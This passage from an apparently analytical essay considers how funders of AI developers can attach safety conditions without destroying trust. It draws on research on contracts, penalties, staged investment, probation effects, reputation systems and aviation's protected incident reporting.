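The drop is large, but it came after the first players heard that their partner had refused to sign the contract again, which would make most people suspicious whatever they thought of contracts. A developer that declines to renew a safety condition gives its backers a similar reason for suspicion. The experiment is stronger evidence that cooperation under a contract builds little trust than that the contract destroys existing trust.

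*Adverse effects of control* (Herz and Zihlmann, 2024) tested a control mechanism in a setting closer to real work, with people doing paid online tasks. Performance fell on difficult tasks but not on simple ones, mainly among workers who cared about more than the pay. This suggests that close supervision could harm the work of safety researchers, who do difficult work and often chose it because they worry about AI. It gives less reason to worry about checking whether a company kept its logs.

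### Do companies react like people?

A company's managers and staff can feel insulted by a condition, but they also answer to investors, and a manager who resents the condition may still comply because the next payment depends on it. The company's safety team may welcome a condition that gives it an argument against a hasty release. Nobody in these experiments had a colleague whom the condition would help.

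In *The Hidden Costs and Returns of Incentives*, Ernst Fehr and John List (2004) ran the game with fines with chief executives from Costa Rica's coffee industry. The executives were more trusting and trustworthy than students, but the threat of a fine backfired with them too, so seniority evidently doesn't remove the effect. However, the executives played as individuals for modest sums, without a board or a rival.

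Research on real contracts is less discouraging. WashU's *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships* describes a survey of senior managers in which Todd Zenger and Laura Poppo found that contracts help to generate trust. A contract can make clear what each side expects, so neither mistakes a misunderstanding for bad faith. But managers who already trust a partner may put more effort into the contract, and a survey cannot easily separate the two effects.

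*How Contracts Influence Trust and Distrust* (Lumineau, 2017) traces a long debate over whether contracts displace trust. According to Imbert's *Contractual Effects on Trust in Interorganizational Relationships*, researchers have more recently looked at what contracts contain instead of only whether one exists. The newer question is more useful to a backer, because a clause on how to handle unexpected problems and a clause listing punishments may have quite different effects, even in the same document.

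Penalties can also protect people who cooperate. In an experiment by Bettina Rockenbach and colleagues, 84 students chose in each of 30 rounds between a group that allowed punishment and one that did not, then decided how much to pay into a shared pool (Scientific American's *Threat of Punishment Is Key to Cooperation*). Most avoided the group with punishment at first, but almost everyone had joined it by the end. A careful developer might likewise prefer to compete where careless rivals are penalized.

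### Starting small

Staged support could avoid part of the conflict if trust grows with the stakes. Joel Watson's *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999) models two partners who each know whether they are trustworthy but not whether the other is. Either can betray the other for an immediate gain, so each might be too afraid to start with everything at stake. They can still cooperate if they start small and raise the stakes gradually. Untrustworthy partners tend to betray early, when the other has little to lose.

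How early an untrustworthy partner takes the money depends on its patience. Suppose a backer puts 20, 30 and 50 at risk in three stages. At each stage, the partner can behave well and earn 10% of the stake, or take all of it and end the relationship. The table shows what taking the money at each stage is worth to an untrustworthy partner.

| When it takes the money | If it values each later stage half as much as the one before | If it values all stages equally |
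|---|---|---|
| First stage | 20 | 20 |
| Second stage | 17 | 32 |
| Third stage | 16 | 55 |

The impatient partner takes the first 20, so the backer learns what it needed to know while losing fairly little. The patient partner behaves well twice, then takes 50. In this example, waiting is better for any partner that values money at the next stage at more than about 57% of its value now. Adding more small stages at the start would not expose the patient partner, since it would behave well in those too.

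Joel Sobel modelled this danger in *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), using an adviser who may be a friend or an enemy. An enemy can give honest advice while little depends on it, build a reputation, and then deceive the listener when the stakes are high enough. The listener's growing confidence is reasonable, because most advisers who have been honest so far may well be friends, but it also makes the final deception profitable.

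This matters even if a developer isn't planning a betrayal. Its leaders may be sincere while their models are weak and a delay does them little harm. They may decide differently when a delay could lose them the leading position in the industry, or new leaders may have replaced them by then. Developers with long-term investors can also be patient, so a backer learns less from their early good conduct than from that of a partner who needs money quickly.

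Starting small limits the loss to a bad partner, but it gives up some of the gains from working with a good one. *Building Trust* (Melis Kartal, Wieland Müller and James Tremewan, 2021) examined this trade-off using repeated trust games in which the first player did not know what kind of partner they had. For a safety laboratory that needs expensive computing power from the first day, a small first payment might buy nothing useful.

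People sometimes trust suddenly and on a large scale. *Normal acts of irrational trust* (Weber, Malhotra and Murnighan, 2005) gives the example of companies that fund an expansion before working out the details of a new contract, and notes that such acts can look unwise and even dangerous. Discovery Loop's first investors did something similar, though they at least knew the founders' work.

Gradual steps may be more useful between rivals. In *One Step at a Time* (Ye et al., 2020), groups played a game in which a shared project succeeded only if every member contributed. The required contribution was high from the start for some groups, jumped from low to high for others, and rose in small steps for a third set. The third set was the most successful at reaching the high level together.

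Unlike a laboratory racing its competitors, no member of those groups could profit by betraying the rest. Each one only had to believe that the others would contribute. The result is therefore of little use for catching a careless developer, but it may help developers that would accept a demanding safety standard if they were sure their competitors would too. They could first agree on something easy, such as a common format for incident reports, and move on to limits on training later.

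### After probation

Good conduct under a condition may not last once the condition ends. *The Effect of Employment Protection on Worker Effort* (Andrea Ichino and Regina Riphahn, 2005) followed 545 men and 313 women whom a large Italian bank had hired for office jobs. The bank could dismiss them easily for the first twelve weeks, after which the law protected them. Weekly absences rose once the protection began, especially among the men.

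During probation, these workers had an ordinary reason to come to work with a cold, and that reason went away when probation ended. Most of them had probably not deceived the bank about their character, but an employer who judged them on the first twelve weeks would have expected fewer absences than it got. A developer's conduct before its last safety review may likewise be better than its conduct afterward.

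A backer can't use this comparison to estimate how much a developer's conduct would worsen. Staying at home when ill is sometimes the right decision, whereas skipping a safety test to save time is much harder to defend. A developer also usually has other reasons to remain careful after one backer's condition lapses, such as the risk of lawsuits and the need to raise more funding, while the bank's new employees had suddenly become hard to dismiss.

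### Should AI companies get the benefit of the doubt?

People who deal with AI companies disagree about how much good faith to show them. Open Philanthropy bet on good faith with its 2017 grant to OpenAI, and the European Commission made a more limited bet when it gave companies that signed its code a year of grace. The argument in both cases was that a company will be more open with someone who is trying to help. Williams and Freund took a related view of Anthropic, preferring that it retreat honestly from its pause commitment than maintain a promise it would not keep. If critics punish such honesty as harshly as a broken promise, other companies will learn to keep unrealistic promises on paper.

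Critics within the AI safety community reply that this attitude suits an earlier period, when less was at stake. They think friendships between researchers inside and outside the companies make outsiders too gentle. The people inside may well be sincere and competent, but they work under commercial pressure and believe their own company is a safer winner than its rivals. A leader with that belief could think it right to reveal as little as possible while appearing open. The critics give no credit for essays and carefully worded statements of concern, because such a leader could easily produce them.

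One of these critics would give credit according to how much a company sacrifices by acting. For example, a company could let outside assessors publish without its approval, support a law it had opposed as bad for its business, or report an incident before anyone else discovers it. The critic saw only a 20% chance that any leading developer would report an incident this way within a year. Anthropic's agreement with METR goes some way towards letting outside assessors publish without approval.

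The critics also recognise that their approach could discourage openness. Anthropic and OpenAI publish more about their safety problems than several competitors do, which gives people more to attack. If public anger depends mainly on what companies reveal, those that disclose less will look better. Potential whistleblowers may also keep quiet if they expect the public to shame them along with their employer.

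The critics have the better case on asking for evidence, and the defenders have a good point about how to react to bad news. A backer can believe that a developer means well and still ask to see its logs, because sincere people also misjudge risks. It can also help a developer that frankly admits a problem. A cashier has little reason to take offence at a daily till count when the shop counts every till, including the manager's.

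### Conditions that accuse nobody

The cashier's example suggests applying the same rule to everyone, because a developer learns nothing about a backer's private opinion from a duty that all its competitors share. The experiment in which a minimum requirement bound both parties also supports this. A backer could accept duties of its own, such as paying on time once the developer passes a review, keeping the developer's secrets, and letting a third party decide disputes.

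Rules that apply to every developer make it harder to learn which ones are careful by choice. If all of them must test their models, a backer learns little from passed tests about what any of them would do without the rule. Malhotra and Murnighan make this point about contracts. A backer can look at what a developer does beyond the minimum, for example whether it reports near misses that no rule covers. This only works if the rules leave some safety work to the developer's choice, so a contract that specifies every detail would deprive the backer of some of this evidence.

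A contract can combine enforceable terms with a plain statement of what both sides are trying to achieve. In *Norms and Contracting*, Kessler and Leider (2011) had people make simple contracts before playing four different games. In every game, the most effective contract included an unenforceable "handshake" agreement to do what was best for both. In three of the games, the handshake alone did at least as well as any combination with enforceable terms. Safety is a harder case because most of the people at risk are not parties to the agreement, but a shared statement of purpose is easy to add and may help staff decide what to do in situations the clauses do not cover.

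A reputation system is another alternative to punishment by the backer. Kuwabara, in *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust*, argues that such systems can strengthen trust, whereas enforcement by contract weakens it. For AI, a public record of kept and broken promises would let a developer earn the trust of several backers at once. The record would have to reward prompt reporting, or developers would protect their reputations by reporting less.

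Protecting honest reports addresses the original objection most directly. American aviation has done this since the 1970s. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days to a system run by NASA can generally avoid a fine or suspension. NASA removes the names before sharing the reports. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, so it does not give pilots permission to be reckless.

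A backer could promise not to withhold money because of an incident that the developer reported promptly and did not cause deliberately. The backer should still be able to require repairs, pause the dangerous work and insist that the developer compensate anyone it harmed. Otherwise the developer would have less to lose from an incident, and so less reason to be careful. The developer should lose this protection if it conceals an incident, or if its monitoring is too poor to notice an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

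A private backer can promise not to hold an honest report against the company, but it can't stop a prosecutor from demanding the report or a victim from using it in court, and the company's lawyers will know that. Removing names would not hide much either, because there are so few leading developers. Legislators would have to decide how far an honest report may be used against the company that made it, while leaving victims free to prove their case with other evidence.
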